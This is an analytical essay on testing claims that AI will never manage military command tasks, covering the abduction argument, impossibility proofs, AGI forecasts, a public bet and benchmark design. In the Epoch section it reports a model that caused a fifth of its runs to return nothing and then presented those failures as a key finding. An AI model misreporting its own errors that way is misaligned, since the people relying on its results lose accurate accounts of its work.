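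Waiting does provide some evidence about an undated claim. Suppose a planner gives a 50% chance that AI will never manage the patrol. If AI will eventually manage it, she gives it a 5% chance of succeeding in each year until it does. After 20 years without a success, she should raise her probability of "never" to about 74%, and after 40 years to 89%, but never to 100%. If she expected any success to come only after 2040, earlier failures should hardly change her estimate.

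A sceptic who wants to justify "never" now, without waiting to see what AI can do, has to give a reason why the task is impossible or forbidden. People give very different reasons, and an AI doing the task would refute only some of them.

### Five kinds of limit

| Kind of claim | Military example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical impossibility | No software can examine every possible weapon-control program and always say correctly whether it could run forever | A mistake in the proof |
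| Limit of one type of system | Language models will never calculate a brigade's fuel needs reliably | A language model that does it |
| Limit on all machines | No machine will ever exercise a commander's judgment | Any machine that does it |
| Moral or legal bar | Machines must not decide to kill | No event, since breaking a rule doesn't show that the rule is wrong |
| Prediction about permission | No navy will ever let software fire a torpedo without a person's approval | One navy that allows it |

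People often state a limit of one type of system as though it applied to all machines. In the Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, William Barry and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College consider how to calculate the time and fuel an infantry brigade needs to drive from an airfield to a defensive position. This takes a talented planner several hours. Barry and Wilcox do not trust generative AI to do it, but they expect a hybrid system, which adds explicit rules and logic, to do it in seconds. Wood and colleagues complain that writers often say "AI" when they mean one kind of system, or don't make clear what they mean. The difference matters for a force that will fight in 2040, because it will not be using the chatbots of 2026.

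Moral and legal bars can also sound like limits on ability. In the Computer Weekly headline *AI can never be given control over combat decisions, Lords told*, "can never" refers to what people may allow. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the US Defense Department similarly requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A government would not need such a rule if it believed that machines could not choose targets.

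A prediction that militaries will never permit AI to do a task can prove false without any change in the technology. Navies have allowed the Phalanx gun to fire automatically at incoming missiles since the 1980s, so a claim that no navy would ever let software fire a weapon has been false for decades. Forecasters also need to define what counts as human approval. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, repeats a report that Israel's Lavender system identified targets so quickly early in the Gaza war that commanders had only 20 seconds to decide on each. An officer who approves a strike in 20 seconds is formally in the loop but has little chance to judge whether the target is right.

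Many arguments mix several kinds of limit. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) draws on published research and interviews with defence practitioners, lawyers and people who introduce AI into organisations. It identifies technical limits, legal accountability and the role of private companies as obstacles to using AI in British battlefield command. Better software could remove the technical limits without resolving who is legally accountable.

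### Hunter and Bowen on command

*We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, by the international relations scholars Hunter and Bowen (2023), makes the fullest argument for a technical limit. The argument depends on a distinction between three kinds of reasoning. In deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. In induction, people generalise from past cases. In abduction, they look for the explanation that makes the best sense of what they have seen.

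Suppose an officer is listening to an enemy division's radios and they fall silent. If she expects an attack because silence came before one in eight of ten earlier cases, she is using induction. She might instead suspect that the enemy has discovered the eavesdropping and wants her to notice the silence. This inference is abduction, and it may be right even if nothing like it has happened before.

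The argument runs as follows:

1. War has no fixed rules or complete list of moves. Enemies deceive and adapt, and chance upsets plans.
2. Commanders therefore have to make decisions that past cases cannot settle, which takes abductive reasoning and the judgment to know when to use it.
3. Machine learning, the method behind today's AI, relies on induction.
4. Induction and abduction are not interchangeable, so more data or computing power will not turn one into the other.
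5. AI will therefore remain of limited use in command, in a single battle as much as in a whole war.

Hunter and Bowen conclude that command decisions "require judgement, which is something AI technologies cannot do". They are responding partly to Dear, whose 2019 article on AI and decision-making they cite several times.

Hunter and Bowen's title claims more than these steps support. Even if every step is correct, the argument establishes only a limit of machine learning, while "never" also covers whatever replaces it. They address this in a note, where they say that general AI exists only in science fiction and that no known research programme could lead to it. They rely on Erik Larson's book *The Myth of AI*, which came out in 2021, before ChatGPT. A judgment about the research programmes of 2021 is weak support for a claim about all future machines.

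It is also risky to infer what a system can do from how engineers trained it. Natural selection has no foresight and works only on what has already succeeded, yet it produced animals that plan. Developers train language models on past examples, and these models can carry out long deductions. This does not prove that they can also reason abductively, but inductive training does not rule it out.

Much then depends on what abduction means. Philosophers usually mean inference to the best explanation, which engineers have been trying to automate for years. Datanami's *U.S. Pursues ‘Abductive’ Reasoning to Divine Intent* (2018) describes a DARPA programme to build software that would generate rival interpretations of events from confusing and possibly deceptive information. One of the companies involved said at the time that nobody yet had a method that worked on a large scale. A current language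 model will readily list several explanations for a silent radio network, including a ruse, and select one as the most likely. Researchers could test whether it ranks them as well as an experienced intelligence officer does.

Barry and Wilcox, who endorse the argument, define abductive logic differently, as "deciding in the face of the unknown and unknowable". If the facts are unknowable, it is hard to show that anybody decides well. The US Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* points out that a failed plan may have been the best one available, and that a successful plan may have rested on a false pattern in the data. The claim that machines cannot do abduction is testable under the philosophers' definition, and looks doubtful. Under the definition in *Neocentaur*, neither that claim nor the claim that generals can do abduction can be refuted.

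Hunter and Bowen consider undecidability the biggest hurdle. A problem is undecidable if no procedure can give the right answer in every case. They cite a 2019 proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering is complicated enough to imitate any computer program, so no algorithm can work out who will win from every position. War is surely no simpler. But people play Magic well without solving every position, and no general has ever calculated the outcome of a war. Undecidability prevents a machine from always being right, which is a much higher standard than outperforming the officer who would otherwise be in charge.

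Hunter and Bowen later defended the same position on the Angry Planet podcast, in the episode *The Horror of AI Generals Making Command Decisions*. The episode's summary includes the statement that "Targeting things is a command decision". By that broad definition, armed forces already rely on software for a good deal of command. Hunter and Bowen would then have to argue that machines do it badly, which depends on evidence about particular systems and wars.

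### Judgment as the choice of goals

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, make a narrower claim that does not depend on any theory of machine reasoning. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape on a radar screen is a warship. Judgment means deciding how much each outcome matters, such as how bad it would be to sink a ferry by mistake compared with letting a warship escape. AI makes prediction easier, and they expect this to make judgment more valuable, just as cheaper bread increases demand for butter.

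Whether a machine can replace people in a task depends on how good the data is and how hard it is to say what the organisation wants.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (mistaken targets) |
| **Difficult judgments** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

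Military operations tend to fall in the bottom right of this table, and opponents have a reason to keep them there. If AI gets good at solving a problem, an intelligent enemy will change it. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect full automation mainly in logistics and administration. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they again argue that greater reliance on AI will make people more important in war.

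A task can move from one cell of the table to another, so this is mostly a claim about present conditions. Better sensors could supply the missing data. Goldfarb and Lindsay acknowledge that one human decision can govern thousands of machine actions if commanders can specify in advance what should happen in each situation. In 2020 that meant writing precise conditions into software. A language model can now apply a general instruction in plain English to a case that the person who wrote it did not foresee, so officers may be able to delegate more than the table suggests, though the model may misunderstand them.

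They argue more firmly that AI is of little help in choosing the goals themselves. This is partly true by definition. If judgment means deciding what a country values enough to fight for, a machine that made the decision would be replacing the government, and most people would object even if it chose wisely. The limit is therefore more moral than technical. It also allows a machine to do nearly everything a captain does at sea after ministers and admirals have set the aims and the rules of engagement.

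### Whether machines understand

An essay in Military Strategy Magazine examines what follows if, contrary to strategists' usual assumption, engineers can't reproduce biological intelligence in silicon. Such a limit would apply to any computer. The essay draws on the computer scientist J. Mark Bishop, who argued in 2021 that an unbridgeable "humanity gap" separates machine problem-solving from human problem-solving.

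Bishop relies partly on the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook to answer questions written in Chinese, and the people outside believe that he speaks the language. Searle concludes that following a program can never by itself produce understanding. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, and the essay does not take a side.

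The thought experiment gives a navy little guidance even if Searle is right. It assumes that the man's answers are perfectly good. A submarine run by the same method would complete its patrol without understanding anything, and the enemy would notice no difference. M. L. R. Smith takes this view in *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026), saying that what matters for his analysis is what the systems can do.

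Bishop also predicts how AI will behave, which matters more. He expects it to keep improving but always to remain capable of absurd mistakes. The essay gives several examples. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, lost to an amateur who distracted it in a corner while he slowly surrounded its stones. Marines turned somersaults or hid under cardboard boxes to fool a DARPA system meant to detect approaching people. Hunter and Bowen mention a similar weakness in software that beat an F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights in 2020. They cite Goldfarb and Lindsay's point that a simpler threat fooled the software after it had adapted to complicated ones.

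These failures are a good reason to be cautious about machines in war, because an enemy will search for such weaknesses. People also fall for crude tricks, and commanders have lost armies to them. Bishop's "always" is a claim about all machines, present and future, but the examples come from particular systems built before 2024, so they don't show that the weaknesses are permanent.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) draws on Aristotle to argue for a similar limit. On this view, people acquire good judgment through practice and habit, which teach them to take pleasure in acting well and to feel shame when they don't. The paper contends that this lets people have insights that AI systems cannot. It mentions the case of the "naked soldier", in which a sniper may lawfully shoot an enemy who is bathing. Many soldiers in that position have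 found they could not kill him.

The contrast between habit and rules was a good objection to older AI, whose rules programmers wrote by hand. It is weaker against neural networks, which learn from examples and corrections, a process closer to practice than to memorising a rulebook. The point about shame is harder to answer. A model can learn to hesitate, as people do, before shooting a bathing man, but few researchers would claim that it feels ashamed. If the feeling is what matters morally, that is an argument for keeping the decision with a person, however well the machine imitates one.

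### What impossibility theorems rule out

Mathematicians can justify "never" in a way that philosophers and military historians cannot, but their proofs apply only to terms as they define them. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, by Panigrahy and Sharan, proves that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once.

Each property has a strict definition. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know". People trust it if they assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

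The simplest version of the proof concerns an AI, A, that checks whether computer programs eventually stop. A program G asks A whether G itself will stop. G runs forever if A says yes and stops at once if A gives any other answer. An accurate A cannot say yes, because G would then run forever, so A gives some other answer and G stops. Anyone who trusts A can prove that G stops, but A can never say so. A person can therefore solve a problem that A cannot, which means that A does not reason at human level.

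The proof adapts ideas that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing published in the 1930s. Panigrahy and Sharan extend it to planning, to finding routes through networks and to AI that gives calibrated probabilities. "Planning" here means finding a sequence of moves from a starting state to a goal, or proving that none exists. Unlike in campaign planning, the problem includes an exact program for every move.

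The theorem rules out an infallible checker for all possible weapon software. Engineers can still verify particular programs by writing them in a form that is easy to check. The theorem also doesn't rule out an AI that makes occasional mistakes but outperforms every general in history, since no general has met its standard of accuracy. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser versions of the three properties could coexist and still be useful in many practical applications.

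The proof also does not depend on anything special about people. Given the assumption that A is accurate, a second machine could follow the same steps and correctly output that G stops, although somebody could then write another program that the second machine gets wrong. People have the same trouble with questions about themselves. For example, a general who must answer yes or no cannot truthfully answer the question "Will you answer no?"

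The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human mathematical insight exceeds that of any machine. Critics reply that the argument requires people to be certain their own reasoning is sound, and that people cannot be certain of this. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their work from Lucas and Penrose's claim. The first version of their paper, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), called an accurate system "safe" and a human-level one "AGI". Someone who read only that title could easily mistake the paper for a proof that safe AGI, in the ordinary sense of those words, is impossible.

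### Writers who expect machines to take over

Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI to exceed human abilities within a decade and thinks it will overturn all of military strategy. Zweibelson (2023) had described human operators as "falling off the loop" because they could not keep up with faster machines. He thinks AI passes the limits sceptics propose almost as quickly as they can propose them, and that creativity is now the last limit they have left. But he allows that progress might stop permanently just short of AGI.

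Lacey writes that AI will entirely control military operations after 2030, at least in the decisive early engagements, and that any country that insists on keeping people in the loop will lose. Commanders would still have to express their intent before the fighting began. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation in a similar case, where one human judgment governs many machine actions. They disagree with Lacey mainly about how often a commander can foresee enough to give such an order.

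Lacey makes his predictions conditional on AGI, which he expects by 2035 even if the forecasts of AI company leaders prove far too optimistic. He gives no date by which machines must have taken over, so his first prediction is of the "one day" type and cannot be refuted. The second is more testable, because a country that kept people in the loop could beat one that didn't, but no war has tested it yet.

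The US Army War College Press predicts nearly the opposite in its foreword to Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026), where it says that advantage in decision-making "will not come from replacing military judgment with faster computation". (According to a note, the foreword was written with AI assistance.) Each prediction may be right about different tasks. When a ship has seconds to stop a missile, requiring a person to approve each shot is a serious handicap. On a sixty-day submarine patrol, most decisions can wait a few minutes, so a captain may lose nothing by making them slowly.

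### What the proofs and Maven show

AI's successes in mathematics in 2026 are some of the best evidence against the idea that it can only repeat patterns from its training. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. In November, a system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the power of quantum computers, on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, wrote that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

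These results count directly against one step in Hunter and Bowen's argument. Systems trained by machine learning produced long chains of deduction that no human had found, so their training did not confine them to induction. The results also weaken Barry and Wilcox's claim that generative AI will by design inhibit novel recommendations. War on the Rocks had earlier made a similar point using AlphaGo's 37th move in a 2016 game of Go against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be crucial.

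Proofs invented by machines are much weaker evidence about command. A mathematician states the problem exactly, and a computer or a patient expert can check the answer. A failed attempt uses only computing time, so the system can make thousands of them. Nobody is trying to deceive it, and the axioms do not change halfway through. A commander has none of these advantages. If machines can invent proofs, it is harder to argue that they cannot invent a plan. But the proofs are not evidence of whether a machine would recognise a bad plan before people died carrying it out.

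NATO now uses AI in its command posts, so a prediction that it would never do so would be wrong. Its Maven Smart System brings together information from many sources for commanders and their staff. Smith reports that NATO declared the system fully operational in August 2026, after testing it across its operational command, and that about 550 people used it in exercises at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre.

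Maven's adoption is weak evidence about whether a machine can command. The 550 people were still there, and an exercise has no real enemy trying to confuse the software. James Johnson wrote for the European Leadership Network that machines "cannot reliably complement or augment, let alone replace" people in command decisions. NATO's commanders evidently disagree with the part about complementing and augmenting, but their decision to use the system shows only that they believe it is reliable enough. A published record of its errors would be better evidence of its reliability.

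The American version, Maven, has been used in war. Lacey says that Maven made targeting five times faster and that adding Anthropic's Claude made it another ten times faster. According to Lacey, this allowed American forces to carry out more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. That pace shows that software can take over much of the staff work behind an air campaign. It is not evidence that the targets were well chosen or that hitting them advanced the war's aims. The chatbot error that almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship happened in the same war.

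### The record of past limit claims

When Dear gave the MPs his list of lost bets, he said that "everybody who has bet against AI progress has been wrong", and predicted that AI would next prove capable of judgment and of controlling vehicles. He did not name anyone who had made the bets. Several well-known claims suggest that people who doubted AI said quite different things.

| Task | Claim | Type | Result |
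|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | David Levy, a chess master, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years | Deadline | He won the bet in 1978 |
| Chess | Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, speculated in 1979 that no program built only for chess would beat everyone | Never, for one type of system | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Chess | Garry Kasparov said in 1988 that no computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000 | Deadline | A computer did so within a year |
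| Go | Piet Hut, an astrophysicist, said in 1997 that it might take a hundred years or longer | Not soon | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 |
| Mathematics | Lucas (1961) and Penrose (1989) argued that no machine can match human mathematical insight | Never, for all machines | Unsettled |
| Mathematics | The median AI researcher in a 2024 survey expected AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize importance in about 2054 | Not soon | AI did so in 2026 |

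Levy's bet refutes Dear's statement as he worded it, because Levy bet money against AI progress by a set date and won. Anyone who had bet against the failed forecasts about radiologists and AI-written code would also have won. Dear is right that many doubters have been badly wrong, and the errors in Go and mathematics were enormous. But most of the doubters in the table said "not soon" or set a deadline, and only Hofstadter's "never" has clearly failed. Even he was guessing about only one type of system, since he allowed that a generally intelligent program might beat everyone at chess.

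Some experts also judged the pace of progress well. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, argued in 2007 that a machine could reach the top level at Go within ten years. He was right about the date, although he expected the machine to rely more on brute calculation than on learning. Mathematicians had known since the 1940s that bluffing is part of the best strategy in simplified versions of poker, so there was never much reason to think that it required a human mind. Yet Dear said people had believed that humans would always be better at it.

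Dear's list also has a selection effect. An undated claim that AI will never do a task can be proved wrong but not right, so the only settled claims are the failed ones. Suppose people have made 100 such claims, of which 60 are true, and AI has so far done the task in 25 of the other 40. The sceptics were wrong in all 25 settled cases, even though most of the 100 claims are correct. A perfect record of failure among settled claims therefore doesn't show whether AI has few permanent limits or many.

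Zweibelson's evidence has a related weakness. He cites a survey in which 41% of experts answered "never" when asked when AI would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. He dates it to 2014, though the figure appears to come from a poll taken at a 2006 conference and reported later by other researchers. The survey shows that "never" was once a common answer among specialists, but not that they were wrong, because people still disagree about whether any system can do this yet.

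To measure how accurate sceptics have been, researchers would need a list of claims about AI's limits collected before anyone knew the results, including claims about tasks that AI still cannot do. Many of these tasks are physical. Barry and Wilcox quote the computer scientist Donald Knuth as saying that AI had succeeded at essentially everything that requires thinking but not at most of what people and animals do without thinking. They also quote Jack Watling, a specialist in land warfare, who thinks it unlikely that autonomous systems will match the movements of an infantry section "in the foreseeable future". Watling gave no date and did not claim that they never will.

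Dear's two predictions differ in the same way. People can see whether a vehicle arrives, so his forecast about vehicles needs only a date and a list of types for someone to bet against it. His prediction about judgment is harder to test because the writers who say that machines lack judgment use the word in at least three senses. Goldfarb and Lindsay mean choosing what matters, Hunter and Bowen mean knowing which kind of reasoning to use, and the Aristotelians mean a trained moral sense. A machine could acquire one of these without the others, and Dear and his opponents could then both say they had been right.

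## How to state a limit on AI so that it can be tested

At the House of Commons Defence Committee's February hearing, Keith Dear said that many people in defence would dismiss Mike Martin's idea of an AI that designs and runs its own weapons, and asked what would change their minds. Martin replied that organisations evolve only when they face extinction, so the ministry would act only under a threat to national survival. His answer explained what might make the ministry act, but not what evidence would persuade a sceptic that such an AI works. Dear tried again, telling the committee that it had "a real power" to name the evidence that would convince it, so that others could set benchmarks and try to meet them. Martin turned to the ministry's "analogue" habits, and no member named a benchmark.

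Few people could have answered on the spot, because a claim has to be quite detailed before events can prove it wrong. Dear should give the MPs the same detail about his own forecast. If he expects AI to control vehicles of all types, he should say which failure, by which date, would convince him that he was wrong.

### The parts of a testable claim

Anyone who claims that AI has a limit needs to state the task, the type of system, the conditions, the people it is compared with, the threshold for success, the deadline and who will judge the result. Most of these belong in the resolution criteria of any forecast. The type of system and the human comparison need special care here, because people can rescue a failed claim by changing either one, saying that the winning machine was not really AI or that a better officer would have beaten it.

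*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for part of this work. Writers on military AI fill in how engineers built or trained the system, what it can do, which step of the work it performs and how people control it. They should also say whether the software advises, recommends or acts. The template is for policy documents, so it has no fields for a comparator, a threshold, a deadline or a judge.

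Consider the claim "AI will never exercise command judgment". The table turns it into a test for submarine command, with invented numbers.

| Part | Possible wording | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Command a simulated sixty-day patrol, deciding when to follow a contact, hide, attack or go home | Leading a crew; choosing the aims of the war |
| System | Any software, with nobody choosing among its proposals | Teams of people and software |
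| Conditions | Scenarios new to the developers, against submariners who can change tactics between patrols | Fear, exhaustion and a real enemy |
| Human comparator | Officers who have passed the Royal Navy's submarine command course, in the same scenarios | The very best commanders |
| Success threshold | Judges prefer the software's patrol in at least 59 of 100 scenarios, and it breaks the rules of engagement no more often than the officers | How bad its worst mistakes are |
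| Deadline | The end of 2032 | Everything after 2032 |
| Judge | Three retired submarine captains who do not know which patrols the software commanded | Anything that a patrol's records do not show |

The sceptic's claim is now that no software will pass this test by the end of 2032. The threshold is 59 wins out of 100 so that software is unlikely to pass by luck. If the software and the officers were equally good, the software would win at least 50 comparisons in more than half of tests, but 59 or more in only about 4%. Software whose patrols the judges preferred 65% of the time would pass about nine tests out of ten. The threshold helps the sceptic, because software that only equalled the officers would usually fail. Both sides therefore have to agree beforehand whether the claim is that AI will never match people or never beat them.

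The rewriting also removes much of what people mean by judgment. Somebody else sets the aims of the officers and the software, so the test leaves out judgment in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense of deciding what matters. It also leaves out the moral judgment Aristotelians have in mind. The test comes closest to Hunter and Bowen's concern, because an opponent who changes tactics creates situations that past cases do not cover. They could still object that a simulator's designers have already decided what can happen in it.

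A sceptic may reply that no such test could capture command judgment. Wood and colleagues take this kind of position when they write that "AI outputs are not judgments, but rather outputs". On that definition, the original claim is true whatever machines do, and even a submarine that won every engagement without a crew would not refute it. The definition may be useful in an argument about who is responsible for a death, but it does not help a naval architect decide whether to include crew quarters.

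### A bet on ten tasks

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage have already agreed on a test with most of these parts. Marcus is a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Brundage is a policy researcher who spent six years at OpenAI and expects rapid progress. On 30 December 2024, they published a list of ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

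These stakes imply a minimum level of confidence for Brundage. If p is the probability that AI reaches eight tasks, he breaks even when his expected gain equals his expected loss:

p × 2,000 = (1 − p) × 20,000

p = 20,000/22,000 ≈ 91%

Brundage should therefore accept only if he puts the chance of success above about 91%, and Marcus should accept if he puts it below that. Marcus could think success quite likely and still take the bet, and the two men added a note asking readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. They also promised that each would donate his own sum whoever won, so the result decides only who picks the charities. This doesn't change the break-even point, because Brundage is still risking control of $20,000 to gain control of $2,000.

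The terms address several problems that a military test would share. Ten completely separate systems would not count, though developers may adapt a system to a task with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A panel that both men accept will judge the result. The panel can count a task as feasible even if nobody has built a system to do it, for example because it would not have been profitable. A similar rule would help with submarines, since a navy might forbid the patrol that would prove a sceptic wrong, but judges would then have to rule on a patrol that never took place.

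Marcus and Brundage still had to clarify the terms after drafting them. They specified that the AI would be tested for "arbitrary" mathematical proofs on 20 papers from different fields and must succeed on all 20. The AI may need to read up to N extra pages of other papers, with N to be announced.

The bet is still open, so the verdicts below are estimates.

| Task, in brief | Standing in December 2026 |
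|---|---|
| Follow a new film, and know when to laugh | Probably met |
| Answer searching questions about a new novel | Probably met |
| Write accurate, engaging obituaries and short biographies | Probably met |
| Master almost any new video game within hours | Probably met |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Probably met |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Doubtful |
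| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Open |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Open |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Open |
| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably met |

The evidence is strongest for games. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in six months, the best models went from struggling at the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. That game has been out for years, so it doesn't test learning something new. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the bet's wording, because players have to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9%. For the obituaries and legal briefs, the main worry in 2024 was invented facts. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the weaknesses of Anthropic's newest model are no longer simple errors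 or hallucinations, though that is one experienced user's impression.

The bet's coding task is the doubtful case. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test on private code from real companies, in which the leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, completed the task in 38.8% of its attempts. Those tasks involve changing complicated existing programs, whereas the bet requires writing new ones, but "bug-free" is a very strict standard for either.

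Whether judges find the scientific discovery task met may depend on how they read the word "Nobel". AI proved several long-open mathematical results in 2026, but there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. Judges who count a proof of that calibre as a scientific discovery will probably find the task met.

If the six "probably met" tasks do count as met, Brundage needs two of the other four. Assuming those four are equally likely and independent, each would need a probability of about 69% to justify his 91%. When he made the bet, each of the ten tasks would have needed about 89% on the same assumptions. His position has improved, but the result could still depend on subjective judgements of books and films.

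Marcus has not changed his mind, and in December 2026 he told a conference in Dubai that AGI would not arrive in 2027, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. He complained that current systems lack reliability and deep understanding. Marcus could still hold that view if Brundage won the bet, though both agreed in 2024 that completing eight tasks would be strong evidence of the generality that AGI requires.

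The same arithmetic can help show whether someone who says "never" means it. An officer who believes that no software will pass the submarine test by 2032 should be willing to stake £20 to win £1, since the bet favours him if the chance of a pass is below 1 in 21, or just under 5%. If he refuses, he may dislike gambling or distrust the judges, but he may also think "never" is too strong.

### When benchmark scores and real work diverge

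An existing benchmark may be a poor choice for an MP who wants to take up Dear's offer, because a high score can mislead. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give three reasons in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Benchmark designers often want to compare a new model with older ones, not with people. They also tend to choose work that is easy to grade. Finally, developers sometimes train a model for the benchmark, as a school might coach pupils for one exam.

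Epoch AI's tests on its own work avoid some of these problems, because the researchers graded the results as they would grade a colleague's. In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. Hong and colleagues call that a failed task, because a manager would send the work back. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

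By November there were newer models, and Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A buyer who looked only at the index would have missed this difference in how well they did the work. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor, but still not as well as an employee. In research, the models reused existing ideas and had trouble identifying the important findings.

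These results do not show a permanent limit. Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points between the two reports, and Epoch has already handed basic chart-making over to AI. Its researchers removed that task from the tests because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. Removing it was sensible, but the remaining tasks are the ones AI has not mastered. A ministry should keep solved tasks in its record, because if it dropped them all, it could report year after year that AI was failing.

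Longer assignments create another gap, because a system has to be more reliable each day to complete a longer mission. For a 90% chance of getting through sixty days without a serious failure, it needs a success rate of about 99.8% on each day. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of simulated nine-hour office days, while 13 of the 18 models tested completed fewer than 20%. The comparison is rough, because office work differs from operating a submarine and failures in it are seldom fatal.

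Private test material makes coaching harder. Specific Labs licensed code whose solutions are not on the public internet, and a navy could publish its rules and a few sample scenarios while keeping the rest secret. The navy would have to replace a scenario once a developer had seen it. It should also check the test itself, since Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch had recently reviewed eight benchmarks, had enough information to grade four, and found three of those four flawed.

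Small changes in procedure can matter as much as coaching. MindStudio, a software vendor, points out that OpenAI let GPT-6 Astra keep its reasoning from one step to the next in ARC-AGI-3, but compared its result with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. Letting the model keep its reasoning is fair if the finished product does the same, but the comparison still exaggerates the improvement. A sceptic whose claim specified "under the 2025 procedure" could fairly dispute the result.

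### Definitions that move

Definitions of AGI still varied widely in autumn 2026. Latent Space reported that Greg Brockman of OpenAI already considered GPT-6 Astra to be AGI. Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) describes two forecasts. The investor Nathan Benaich ended his annual list of predictions with "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. In June, a panel of experts and superforecasters had given a median date of 2050 for AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as a person.

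Benaich grades his own predictions every year and, as Lee notes, counts a compound prediction as correct only if every condition comes true. This strict rule cannot help with a prediction that has no conditions. In late 2027, his prediction could be judged right under several existing definitions and wrong under several others.

Sceptics can change a definition too. When a machine does something they had called impossible, they can say that the task never required real intelligence. Sometimes they are right, because people often discover what a task requires only when a machine does it in an unexpected way. They can be honest about the change by admitting that the old claim was wrong and making a new one with its own date. Marcus drew the ten tasks from essays he had published in 2023 and 2024, so anyone can check whether he later asks for more.

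### Why military tests need so many trials

An office can test an AI on last month's work and compare the answers, but a navy has no equivalent test for war. Exercises have safety rules and no enemy trying to kill the crew, and a simulator contains only what its designers know about weapons that may never have been used against each other. Edward Stringer told the MPs that he and Dear had once worked on a programme that aimed to build a virtual world and feed it real intelligence. Planners could use such a world to run many trials cheaply, but an error in the model would affect every trial.

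Rare failures are the hardest to rule out. Suppose a system fails in a proportion f of missions, and the missions are independent. The chance that n missions in a row all succeed is (1 − f)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

For small f, the natural logarithm of 1 − f is close to −f, so nf ≈ 3, and therefore:

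f ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, statisticians can say with 95% confidence after 100 missions without a failure that the failure rate is below about 3%. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 missions without a failure. If each mission were a sixty-day submarine patrol, one submarine would take 493 years to complete them. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4,700 missions.

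The rule also applies to the mathematical task in the bet. Success on all 20 papers would show only that the system fails on fewer than about 14% of such papers.

Treating trials as independent is optimistic, because an enemy who finds a weakness will use it again, as the amateur who beat KataGo did. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in exercises could therefore become nearly 1 in 1 during a war. A software update also makes earlier trials less informative, because engineers may have introduced a new fault while fixing an old one. If they update a vessel's software every month, the vessel may never build up a long record on one version.

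No navy could show that its human captains fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patrols either. The British submarine HMS Vanguard collided with a French one in 2009, HMS Astute ran aground off Skye in 2010, and HMS Ambush hit a merchant ship in 2016. A fair test would hold the software and the captains to the same threshold. But a navy may reasonably ask for more evidence about the software, because one hidden fault could disable every vessel on the same day, while captains make different mistakes.

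Secrecy limits who can judge the test. A ministry will not publish the conditions in which its submarines fail, and outsiders have little reason to trust it if it simply announces success. It could let judges with security clearance see everything and publish their verdict and the criteria they used.

### Air combat as a test case

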